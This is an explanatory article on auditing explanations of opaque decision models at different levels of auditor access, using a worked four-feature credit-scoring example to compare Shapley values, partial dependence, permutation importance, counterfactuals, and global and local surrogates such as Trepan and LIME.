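# Auditing Explanations of AI Models at Different Levels of Access

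## What an explainability audit is, and the levels of access

An explainability audit examines an AI model to find out what drives its outputs and whether the explanations given for them deserve trust. Lenders, employers and welfare offices use AI models to sort applicants, and many of these models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper for financial regulators, treats explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, and names deep learning and large language models as hard cases. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, also requires an explanation to correctly reflect the process that generated the output. This requirement matters to auditors because even a clear explanation can fail to meet it.

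Researchers in this field use the word "audit" loosely. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an empirical study that compares a system's behaviour with what people expect of it, as part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives a more precise definition, written for robustness but easy to apply to explainability. The auditor weighs evidence against a stated claim, within a stated scope, by stated criteria. In an explainability audit, the claim might be that late payments contributed more than any other factor to the rejection of a particular loan application. The evidence the auditor can gather depends on how much access the provider, the organisation that owns or runs the model, allows.

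### Two tasks under one name

Some auditors produce explanations by applying explanation methods to a model whose workings they do not know. They may want to learn, for example, whether an applicant's age affects the result. Other auditors check explanations that the provider has already given. If the provider has told applicants why it rejected them, the auditor checks whether those reasons are true of the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) observe in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that earlier work on auditing often applied explanation methods to models without examining the explanations themselves.

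An auditor who produces explanations chooses the method and the inputs, so the main worry is that the method is poor, whereas an auditor who checks explanations must allow for a provider who may want to look good. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give the example of a company that uses a model to screen job applications. The company has good reason to want to appear fair, it controls both the model and the set-up of the explanation method, and earlier research had shown that people can manipulate such methods to get the explanations they want. Their auditor has only a sample of cases, with the model's decision and the accompanying explanation for each.

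The tasks also overlap. *XAudit* (2022) studies an auditor who receives an explanation with every decision and uses it to learn about the model, in particular whether the model is sensitive to a given feature. The explanations reduce the number of queries the auditor needs, considerably in the average case. But a false explanation would mislead this auditor, so the method depends on the provider being honest or on someone having already checked that it is. An auditor with enough access can also check a provider's explanation by producing one independently. But two explanations of the same decision can differ without either being false, as a small example shows.

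### A credit model with four inputs

The example comes from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, who study the reasons that US lenders give when they refuse credit. In a slightly adapted form, a lender computes each applicant's risk as

score = 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

where every letter is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. H stands for a short credit history, U for high utilisation (the applicant already uses much of the credit available), D for delinquency (late payments) and Q for many recent inquiries by other lenders. The denied applicant has all four and scores 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. The reference input, an imagined good applicant against whom to compare, has none and scores 0.

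The scores are in log-odds. If *p* is the predicted probability that the borrower defaults, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Adding one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so delinquency, at 3 points, multiplies them by about 20. A score of 0 means an even chance of default, which is too risky for a good applicant, so a real scorecard would subtract a constant from everyone's score. Subtracting 7, for instance, puts the reference applicant's risk near 0.1 per cent and the denied applicant's near 92 per cent. The example omits the constant because it cancels in any comparison between two applicants.

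The product H·U makes the model hard to explain. Neither a short history nor high utilisation lowers the applicant's score on its own, but together they lower it by 4 points. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible applicants, so anyone allowed to query the score can learn everything the model does in sixteen queries. With thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion possible applicants, which is closer to what auditors actually face.

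### Forms of explanation

Five forms matter for what follows, and the denied applicant could receive any of them.

An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a widely used kind, the baseline Shapley value. It switches features from the reference input to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each feature makes. Here H and U split their joint 4 points and get 2 each, D gets 3 and Q gets 2.5, and the four numbers add up to 9.5. A lender can turn the attribution into a list of reasons by naming the features with the largest numbers. US law requires lenders to give such a list to people they refuse, and *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) reports that it generally has at most four items. A list of two would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet fixing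 the utilisation alone would take 4 points off the score, more than fixing either item on the list. Shanklin and colleagues remark that if the utilisation entry were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to look at it.

A counterfactual, by contrast, describes a change to the input that would alter the output. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, say that counterfactuals answer "why not" questions. Explainers usually look for the smallest such change, which requires a decision threshold as well as a score. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 6. Lowering the applicant's utilisation brings the score down to 5.5, and the lender approves the loan. Clearing the delinquency instead brings it down only to 6.5, and the lender still refuses. The counterfactual therefore points to utilisation while the two-item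 list points elsewhere, although both follow correctly from the same formula.

A rule states conditions under which the decision stays the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the standard form, from a method called Anchors, in which a rule *A* qualifies if P(*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *A*(*x*′) = 1) ≥ 1 − δ. This means that the model *f* gives the same decision as for the applicant *x* on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs *x*′ that satisfy the rule. With the cut-off at 6, "short history, high utilisation and delinquency" guarantees refusal regardless of inquiries. The shorter rule "short history and high utilisation" fails only for people with neither delinquency nor inquiries, who score 4. Whether the shorter rule is good enough depends on how many such people apply, which an auditor cannot learn by querying the model.

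The last form, the surrogate, is a simpler model that imitates the audited one. According to *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, it is often a decision tree or a list of rules built from the data and the opaque system's predictions. The regulator warns that surrogates often miss interactions between features. For example, the additive formula 2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q, used as a surrogate for the credit model, agrees with it on the denied applicant and the reference input. However, the formula is 2 points too high for everyone who has a short history or high utilisation but not both.

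All these forms come in local and global versions. A local explanation covers one output or a small neighbourhood of inputs, and a global one covers the model's overall behaviour. Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven (2022), in *Algorithm Auditing*, expect designers and researchers to want global explanations, and the people a decision affects, along with judges and regulators looking into discrimination, to want local ones. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. "The short credit history added 4 points" is true of the denied applicant, given the high utilisation. It is false as a general statement about the lender's model, because a short history adds nothing for anyone with low utilisation. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the same point with income, which may settle the decision for one loan applicant but explain little about the model overall if features interact.

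Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region around the input, paired with a simple classifier meant to match the model inside that region. The definition covers Anchors and LIME, which fits a linear surrogate near one input, but not Shapley values, which come with no region. If the region contains only the applicant, the explanation cannot be wrong, but it conveys nothing beyond the decision itself. A region covering all inputs would require the simple classifier to match the model everywhere.

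### The seven levels

Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven proposed seven levels of auditor access in 2022 because they found the usual division into "black box" and "white box" too crude. The 2024 paper keeps these levels and describes them at greater length. Each level after the first adds to the auditor's access, and each is paired with a typical explainability task. The scale has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, since it is meant partly to help businesses find a level of disclosure they can accept. Koshiyama and Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, a company that sells audits.

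| Level | What the auditor holds | Explainability task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Documents and answers about how the provider developed the model; no queries | Checklist |
| 2. Model access ("black box") | Queries with invented inputs | Feature relevance, partial dependence |
| 3. Input access | Also the real inputs used to train and validate the model | Surrogate explanations |
| 4. Outcome access ("grey box") | Also the recorded outcomes | Accuracy of explanations |
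| 5. Parameter control | Also the power to change the model's learned numbers | Stability of explanations |
| 6. Learning goal | Also the training procedure and the objective it pursues | Model complexity |
| 7. White box | Also the model's type and architecture, so everything the developer knows | Full documentation and explanations specific to the model |

For the lender, the levels work roughly as follows. At Level 1 the auditor reads the lender's paperwork to check whether anyone considered explainability. At Level 2 the auditor submits invented applicants and observes their scores, which is enough to estimate how much each feature matters (feature relevance) and how the average score changes as one feature changes (partial dependence). At Level 3 the auditor also gets the real applications and learns which combinations of features are common, so they can fit a surrogate model to the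 cases the lender actually sees. At Level 4 the auditor also gets the repayment records.

At Level 5, the auditor can change the model's numbers without knowing what kind of model it is. For example, the auditor could set the 4 in the formula to zero and see some applicants' scores fall, without being told that the 4 multiplies H·U. At Level 6, the auditor can also retrain the model towards the lender's real objective and study how complex it is, still without knowing its type. The auditor sees the formula itself only at Level 7. Koshiyama and colleagues think this level suits internal auditors and in-house consultants, because it requires confidentiality and intellectual-property agreements.

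At each higher level of the ladder, the auditor's findings are supposed to become more detailed and accurate, and the provider is supposed to conceal less. But Koshiyama and colleagues rate the detail of the feedback "medium" at both Level 2 and Level 3 and "high" at both Level 5 and Level 6, and their ratings for concealment don't change over those steps either. The ratings also cover robustness, fairness and privacy together with explainability, so they are a weak guide to explanations in particular. Detail should never fall with more access, almost by definition, because an auditor at Level 5 can always ignore the parameters and run a Level 2 test. Placing each task at a certain level implies that an auditor needs at least that much access to attempt it, and this is the part of the ladder that could turn out wrong.

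Outside auditors seldom get the higher levels of access. Hartmann and colleagues matched the levels to past audits by researchers and journalists, most of which tested for bias. The auditors of an algorithm used by AMS, the Austrian employment service, had only documents (Level 1) and could not verify their accuracy. Bloomberg's study of the image generator Stable Diffusion and a study of YouTube's recommendations used Level 2 access. A cooperative audit of pymetrics, a firm that sells software for screening job candidates, reached Level 3, and the audit of Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm extended to its parameters and learning goal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access to the most advanced AI systems is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion. Whether queries can suffice is disputed, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*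 (2024) argues that they cannot.

The ladder also groups two kinds of output under Level 2. A lender may return the score or only "approved" or "refused", and an auditor who sees a score of 9.5 learns much more per query than one who sees only a refusal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) separates them, ranking access to a model's output probabilities above plain queries and below access to its parameters.

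### What the words mean

Colour names such as "grey box" are best avoided because authors define them differently. In Koshiyama's scheme, a grey-box auditor has the recorded outcomes but cannot see the model's internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, grey-box access includes some access to the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of what the system did, but not the parameters or the training data. "Query access", "input access" and "outcome access" describe directly what the auditor has, and correspond to Levels 2, 3 and 4. "Parameter access" covers both reading the model's learned numbers and changing them, though an auditor may be able to do only one.

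At Level 4, "outcome" means what really happened, such as whether the borrower repaid, not the model's output, which every auditor from Level 2 upwards can see. The 2022 paper contrasts the model's predictions with "actual outcome data", but the 2024 paper calls the outcome "output *y*", which is easy to mistake for the model's output. Both papers also list "bias in outcome" as a fairness test at Level 3, where the auditor has no recorded outcomes, so the phrase can only refer to the model's own decisions. Real outcomes are also often missing. Hartmann and colleagues note that nobody can know how a rejected job candidate would have performed. Nor can anyone know whether a denied loan applicant would have repaid.

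If an accurate explanation is one that correctly describes the model, Level 4 seems an odd place for the accuracy of explanations. Repayment records show whether the lender's score predicts default, but they do not obviously show whether an explanation of the score is true, since even a model that predicts poorly can be explained correctly. The level given to stability is doubtful for a similar reason, because an auditor can rerun an explanation method with a different random seed, or on a nearly identical applicant, without access to the model's parameters. Later sections test whether accuracy and stability need the levels that the ladder gives them.

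## Explanations from queries alone

An auditor with query access produces explanations by inventing applicants and doing arithmetic on their scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the freedom to invent as an advantage, because the auditor can test a model before anyone uses it and try cases that have not yet come up. But the auditor does not know which invented applicants resemble real ones, and the results of several methods depend on that resemblance.

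### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test starts from the denied applicant, who scores 9.5, and removes one factor at a time. The score falls to 5.5 without the short history, 5.5 without the high utilisation, 6.5 without the delinquency and 7 without the inquiries. Finding these drops of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 takes five queries. They add up to 13.5, more than the applicant's score, because removing either the short history or the high utilisation also removes the 4 points from H·U, so the sum counts those points twice.

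The auditor can also start from the reference applicant and add each factor on its own. The score rises by 0, 0, 3 and 2.5, a total of only 5.5, because the product contributes nothing. An auditor who ran only this test would conclude that credit history and utilisation make no difference to this lender.

Both sets of numbers are correct. Removing a factor shows how much better this applicant would have done if one fact had been different, while adding one shows how much a single blemish hurts an applicant with an otherwise clean record. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 published explanation methods, including LIME, work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they turn the results into one number per feature.

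When a feature such as income has many possible values, the auditor can vary it across its range, keep the rest of the application fixed, and plot the score. This curve is usually called an individual conditional expectation plot (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features*). In the credit model, each curve has only two points.

### Averages over many applicants

Partial dependence is the average of such curves over a set of applicants. For feature *j* and value *v*, with *N* applicants in the set,

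PD_j(*v*) = (1/*N*) · Σ *f*(applicant *i*, with feature *j* set to *v*)

The effect of a short history is PD_H(1) − PD_H(0). Switching H on adds 4 points for applicants with high utilisation and nothing for anyone else, so the effect equals 4 times the share of applicants with high utilisation. If half of the auditor's invented inputs have high utilisation, the effect is 2. If the true share among the lender's applicants is one in ten, the effect for them is 0.4. Delinquency and inquiries have effects of 3 and 2.5 in any population, because neither interacts with another feature.

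From queries alone, the auditor can learn that the average effect of a short history is between 0 and 4 and depends on utilisation, but not where in that range it lies. An auditor at Level 2 can calculate an average, but only for an invented population. Koshiyama and colleagues allow that the provider might share some metadata at this level, such as the variables' names and ranges, but ranges don't help much with skewed features. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that an evenly spaced grid can produce unrealistic values even when the features are independent. If one applicant earns five million a year, almost all the values in a grid of ten incomes from zero to five million are incomes that hardly anyone has.

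Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures something else: how much the model's predictive accuracy depends on a feature. The auditor takes a table of real cases, shuffles one column so that each applicant receives someone else's value, and records how much the prediction error grows. Hooker and Mentch write it as

VI_j = Σ [ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* shuffled)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) ]

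where *L* is the error and *y*ᵢ is what really happened to applicant *i*. The method therefore needs real rows to shuffle and recorded outcomes to compare with, which means outcome access. A feature can move scores a great deal and still have low permutation importance, if the movement has little to do with who repays.

Without outcomes, an auditor can still shuffle a column and measure how far the scores move. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that this measure equals the one that uses outcomes when the error is squared and the model predicts perfectly, which no credit model does. The measure also depends on the population. In a large invented table where each factor is present in half the rows, independently of the others, the average squared change in score is 4.5 for delinquency, 4 each for history and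 utilisation, and about 3.1 for inquiries. If only one row in ten has high utilisation, the figure for history drops to 0.8, and history moves from joint second place to last.

### Sharing out the whole score

One-at-a-time tests count the product H·U twice or not at all. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, counts it once. With *n* factors, factor *i* receives

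φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*. In the baseline version, *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the factors in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference's. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The short history (H) adds to the score only when *S* contains high utilisation (U). The four such sets are {U}, {U, D}, {U, Q} and {U, D, Q}, with weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. These weights sum to one half, so H receives half of the 4 points it adds in each case, which matches the 2 points in the attribution given earlier.

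Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties that only this rule has in full: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and if two games are combined, each player's shares combine in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object that this uniqueness means little for AI models, because researchers define *v* in different ways and get very different results. They favour the baseline version and prove a separate uniqueness result for it. *Explaining Risks* (2025), on financial models, adopts the baseline version for similar reasons.

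| Test on the credit model | H | U | D | Q | What the auditor wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from the denied applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | How much lower would this applicant score without the factor? |
| Add to the reference | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | How much does the factor alone add to a good applicant's score? |
| Partial dependence, half-and-half inputs | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | How much does the factor add on average in this population? |
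| Partial dependence, one in ten with high utilisation | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | The same, in a different population |
| Baseline Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | What is the factor's share of the 9.5-point gap? |

The Shapley values happen to match the partial dependence for half-and-half inputs, but they change with the reference applicant, not with the population. Two other reference applicants also score 0. One has a long history, high utilisation and no other problems. Against this reference, the short history receives all 4 points and utilisation receives none, because both applicants have high utilisation. The other has a short history and low utilisation, and against this reference utilisation receives the 4 points. The leading reason for the refusal is therefore delinquency, history or utilisation, depending on which of three equally good applicants the auditor picks as the reference,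 and the auditor cannot tell from queries which of them is typical.

Computing exact Shapley values also requires the score for every combination of factors. Four factors take 16 queries and twenty take 1,048,576, whereas removing twenty factors one at a time takes 21. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten factors, so tools use a sample of combinations. Kernel SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the Shapley values as the solution to a weighted regression that gives most combinations very little weight. With twenty factors, a combination of one has nearly 50,000 times the weight of a combination of ten. The method samples combinations in proportion to these weights, and its results vary somewhat from run to run.

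### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

An auditor can find the nearest counterfactual by trying each change to the application on its own, then every pair of changes, and so on until the decision flips. This works even if the lender returns only "approved" or "refused".

With the cut-off at 6, either removing the short history or lowering the utilisation is enough. The search treats the two changes as equally near, although people can pay down a card much sooner than they can lengthen a credit history. With the cut-off at 5, no single change is enough, so the auditor tries the six pairs. All of them work except history and utilisation, which together take off only 4 points and leave the applicant at 5.5. These two factors had the largest drops in the removal test, so an applicant who used that test to choose which two factors to fix would still fail.

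The search takes few queries when a small change is enough. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 1,350 ways to change up to three of them, far fewer than the million combinations needed for exact Shapley values. With numerical features, the auditor also has to decide whether a thousand more in income is a smaller change than one fewer late payment. A natural approach is to compare each change with how much that feature varies among real applicants, but the auditor cannot learn this from queries either.

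### Applicants who could not exist

All these methods can produce combinations of features that no real person has. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model uses both gender and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children, and argue that SHAP and partial dependence have the same problem.

Suppose the lender in the credit example stores the product H·U as a fifth input, P, and computes the score as 4·P + 3·D + 2.5·Q. Every real applicant still gets the same score. But if the auditor removes the short history from the denied applicant and leaves P at 1, the score does not change. The baseline Shapley values are now 0 for history, 0 for utilisation and 4 for P. They depend on queries about people who have a short history according to one input and a long one according to another. If the lender's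 interface computed P itself, the auditor could not submit such people, and history and utilisation would get 2 points each again. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use a product feature of this kind to point out that a trained model has also learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them have little bearing on real cases.

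Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation, using data generated from a known linear formula with ten features, five of which had the same coefficient. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models on the data. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked the features similarly for all three kinds of model. When two of the five equal features were strongly correlated (0.9), it ranked those two above the other three for the forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a larger coefficient. The ranking for the linear models did not change. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which are often found together in practice. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a statistical test for the problem, also finds inflated scores for correlated features in simulated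 data.

The cause is extrapolation. If two features always rise and fall together, no training cases have one high and the other low, so a random forest must base its predictions for that region on distant cases. Shuffling a feature creates many queries there. The resulting high importance score can be accurate about the model, whose predictions may change sharply in that region, but it misleads an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats actual applicants.

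The obvious remedy is to draw substitute values only from those that fit the rest of the application. Borgonovo and colleagues offer ways to do this, all of which start from real data. But if two features carry nearly the same information, the restricted version measures only what one adds to the other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that switching to this version changes the interpretation of the method and can, in the worst case, break it.

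### Conditional or interventional

Users of Shapley values disagree about the same choice. Many tools compare the case with an average over real applicants instead of a single reference applicant, and they need a rule for filling in the features outside *S*. Here *X* is a random real applicant and *x* is the one under examination.

Interventional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) ]

Conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S ]

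The interventional version fills in the missing features with values from any applicants, while the conditional version uses only applicants who match *x* on the features in *S*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which real features rarely are.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the difference with a model that ignores one of its two inputs. In a similar credit example, the score is 3·D, where D is 1 for applicants with late payments and 0 for everyone else. Applicants with late payments, and only they, also have a debt collector's entry on record, which the model ignores. Half of all applicants have both, so the average score is 1.5, and an applicant with both scores 3. The interventional version attributes the whole difference of 1.5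 from the average to late payments. The conditional version attributes 0.75 to each fact, because learning either one reveals the score.

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional answer is wrong. On their view, a program's inputs cause its output regardless of how the features are related in the world, and the effect of an input is what happens when someone sets it and leaves the others alone. They note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but computed it interventionally, as an approximation, and they argue that the interventional version should have been the definition. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if a fairness rule forbids the use of a feature and the model doesn't use it, the conditional version may still give that feature a large share and so suggest a violation. In their test on diabetes data, a linear model used only three of ten features, but the conditional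 version gave non-zero shares to the other seven as well.

Defenders of the conditional version consider what someone could infer from only some of the features. Aas and colleagues point out that the conditional average is that person's best guess at the model's output, as measured by squared error, and Covert and colleagues argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the axioms of probability. The conditional version also avoids creating impossible applicants. Giving a share to an unused feature can be informative too, because a model that isn't given race can still track it through neighbourhood. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a mortality model without body mass index and found that the conditional version still gave the index some importance. They suggest using this to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive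 feature, though they concede that checking correlations could do the same.

Conditional values have a drawback too, because they depend on how many features the auditor counts. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a duplicated feature, and the 4·H·U part of the credit model gives an example. If each factor is present in half of all applicants, independently, this part averages 1 point. The denied applicant gets 4, and the 3 extra points are split equally between history and utilisation, 1.5 each. If the lender records utilisation twice, history rises to about 1.67 and each copy of utilisation gets about 0.67, even though the model treats everyone exactly as before. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional values and the other version a "catch-22".

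Chen and colleagues reply that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by interventional and conditional values, and reset the top features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because resetting one input while holding the others fixed is the operation that interventional values measure. In a second experiment, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, the conditional ranking recovered more of the true genes. An audit of a lender's model is closer to the loan experiment, unless the auditor is looking for proxies.

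An auditor's access also limits which version of Shapley values they can calculate. The baseline version needs only queries and one reference input, so it belongs at Level 2. The conditional version requires the auditor to know how real features occur together, and the interventional version requires a sample of real applicants, so both need input access and belong at Level 3. None of these calculations uses recorded outcomes, although Koshiyama and colleagues mention Shapley values at Level 4, among the techniques for auditors who have them.

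## Surrogate models as explanations

Attributions and counterfactuals describe one decision at a time, whereas a surrogate can cover the whole model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines this kind of explanation using a region *A* of inputs, a measure *L* of how badly a candidate surrogate imitates the model on *A*, and a measure Ω of how complicated the candidate is, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a formula. A candidate that nearly minimises *L* approximates the model on *A*, and it counts as an explanation if Ω is also low. The region *A* covers all inputs for a global surrogate and only those near a single case for a local one.

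A surrogate can meet the definition and still imitate the model poorly. If the auditor considers only weighted sums, one of them will have the lowest *L*, even if no weighted sum imitates the model well. The auditor therefore has to report how closely the surrogate imitates the model, as well as the surrogate itself.

### Building a global surrogate

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect or invent a set of inputs.
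2. Query the model on each of them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simple model to those outputs, as if they were the right answers.
4. Compare the two models on fresh inputs and report the fidelity.

None of these steps uses recorded outcomes.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced Trepan, a surrogate method for neural networks. It produces a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a decision. Ordinary tree-building algorithms have few cases for choosing the later questions, because each question divides the data. Trepan can invent as many cases as it needs, and it uses the network to label both the real and the invented ones. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It first extends the tree at the point with the largest product of two numbers, the share of cases that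 reach that point and the share of those that the tree gets wrong. It stops extending the tree at a set size, or at any point where nearly all the cases get the same decision.

Trepan's questions can take the form "are at least *m* of these *n* conditions true?" With the cut-off at 6, two such questions reproduce all the credit model's decisions. The first is whether the applicant has both a short history and high utilisation (two out of two). If so, the second is whether they have delinquency or many inquiries (at least one out of two). If both answers are yes, the model refuses the applicant. Real networks are harder to imitate. On four data sets (heart disease, votes in Congress and two genetics problems), Craven and Shavlik's trees agreed with the networks on 85.7 to 95.9 per cent of test cases.

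Trepan invents a case by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, which can produce the same impossible people as permutation. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data and draw new cases from it, which preserves some of the correlation between features. They prove that with enough samples their tree converges on the one they would get from unlimited queries.

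Their tree for a model of diabetes risk showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the model predicted a lower risk for those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently and might have had advice about diabetes. A ranking of features by influence had missed this effect because it appears only within this group, so none of the diagnoses was in the top 40.

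Both methods require input access because they start from training data. TREPAC, the algorithm in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), creates its training set through queries and uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to estimate how many examples it needs. A PAC guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the surrogate disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The guarantee covers inputs drawn in the same way as the examples, so it does not apply to the lender's actual applicants if the auditor invented the examples.

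### Measuring fidelity

For decisions, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the percentage of inputs on which the surrogate *g* and the model *f* decide alike. For scores it is

R² = 1 − Σ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² / Σ (*f*(*x*) − mean of *f*)²

An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means that *g* does no better than predicting the average score for everyone. The ICO's guidance recommends R² as a measure of a surrogate's accuracy.

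A weighted sum fitted to all 16 possible applicants of the credit model, each counted equally, is

*g* = −1 + 2·H + 2·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

The surrogate's score is 1 point too high for applicants with either a short history or high utilisation, but not both, and 1 point too low for everyone else. Its average squared error is therefore 1. The variance of the lender's scores is about 6.8, so R² is 1 − 1/6.8, or about 0.85.

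That sounds respectable, but with the cut-off at 6 the surrogate gets only 12 of the 16 decisions right. It approves two applicants whom the lender refuses and refuses two whom the lender approves. A "surrogate" that approved everyone would get 13 right, since the lender refuses only three of the 16. Agreement rates are easy to inflate in this way whenever one decision is rare. Bastani and colleagues, only 11.8 per cent of whose patients had diabetes, used the F₁ score instead:

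F₁ = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the refusals that both models make, FP those that only the surrogate makes, and FN those that only the lender's model makes. The weighted sum scores 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33, and a surrogate that approves everyone scores 0. In all six medical comparisons that Bastani and colleagues ran, their trees were closer to the model by this measure than a standard algorithm's trees were, though the margin ranged from 0.003 to 0.082.

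An auditor with real inputs can easily check a surrogate's fidelity. If the surrogate agrees with the model on all 300 applications in a random sample that was not used for fitting, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on no more than about 1 per cent of the lender's applications. Koshiyama and colleagues place surrogates at Level 3. An auditor at Level 2 can already fit one, but cannot establish this bound for real applicants.

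### Local surrogates and LIME

The best-known method for local surrogates is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, developed for models of any kind. LIME first describes the case by components that are either present or absent, such as the words in a text. It then creates variants by switching off random components, queries the model on each variant, and fits a weighted sum that minimises

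*L* = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *x* is the original case, *z* a variant, *z*′ the variant's list of components, and *D* the distance between *x* and *z*. The weight π is 1 for the case itself and shrinks with distance, quickly if the width σ is small and slowly if it is large. To keep the result readable, LIME first selects at most *K* components, using a regression technique that drops weak ones, and then fits the weights. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, a laptop explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 variants.

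The narrowest useful neighbourhood of the denied applicant contains the five cases from the removal test: the applicant and the four people who differ in one factor. The surrogate that fits their scores is

*g* = −4 + 4·H + 4·U + 3·D + 2.5·Q

The exact fit is expected, because the formula has five adjustable numbers and only five scores to match. In this surrogate, short history and high utilisation are the main reasons for the refusal, whereas delinquency and inquiries come first in the global one. Each is right within its region, since the local weights equal the drops in the removal test and the global weights equal the partial dependence for half-and-half inputs.

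LIME's width moves between these two answers. With yes-or-no factors, the squared distance *D*² can simply be the number of factors changed, so every change multiplies a variant's weight by exp(−1/σ²). If the auditor queries all 16 combinations and weights them this way, history and utilisation each get

4 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and delinquency and inquiries keep their 3 and 2.5 at any width. With σ below about 0.95, history and utilisation come first. Between 0.95 and 1.4, delinquency overtakes them, and above 1.4 inquiries do too. LIME draws its variants at random and favours some combinations over others, so its thresholds would differ somewhat. But an auditor who chose 0.9 and another who chose 1.5 would report different main reasons for the same refusal, without either making a mistake. The ICO warns about this problem: it remains unclear how to define the neighbourhood, and small changes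 in its scale can greatly change the explanation.

| What the surrogate fits | H | U | D | Q | R² on all 16 | Decisions matched, cut-off at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 applicants, equal weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 12 of 16 |
| All 16 applicants, LIME's weights with σ = 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 14 of 16 |
| The denied applicant and four single changes | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.41 | 16 of 16 |

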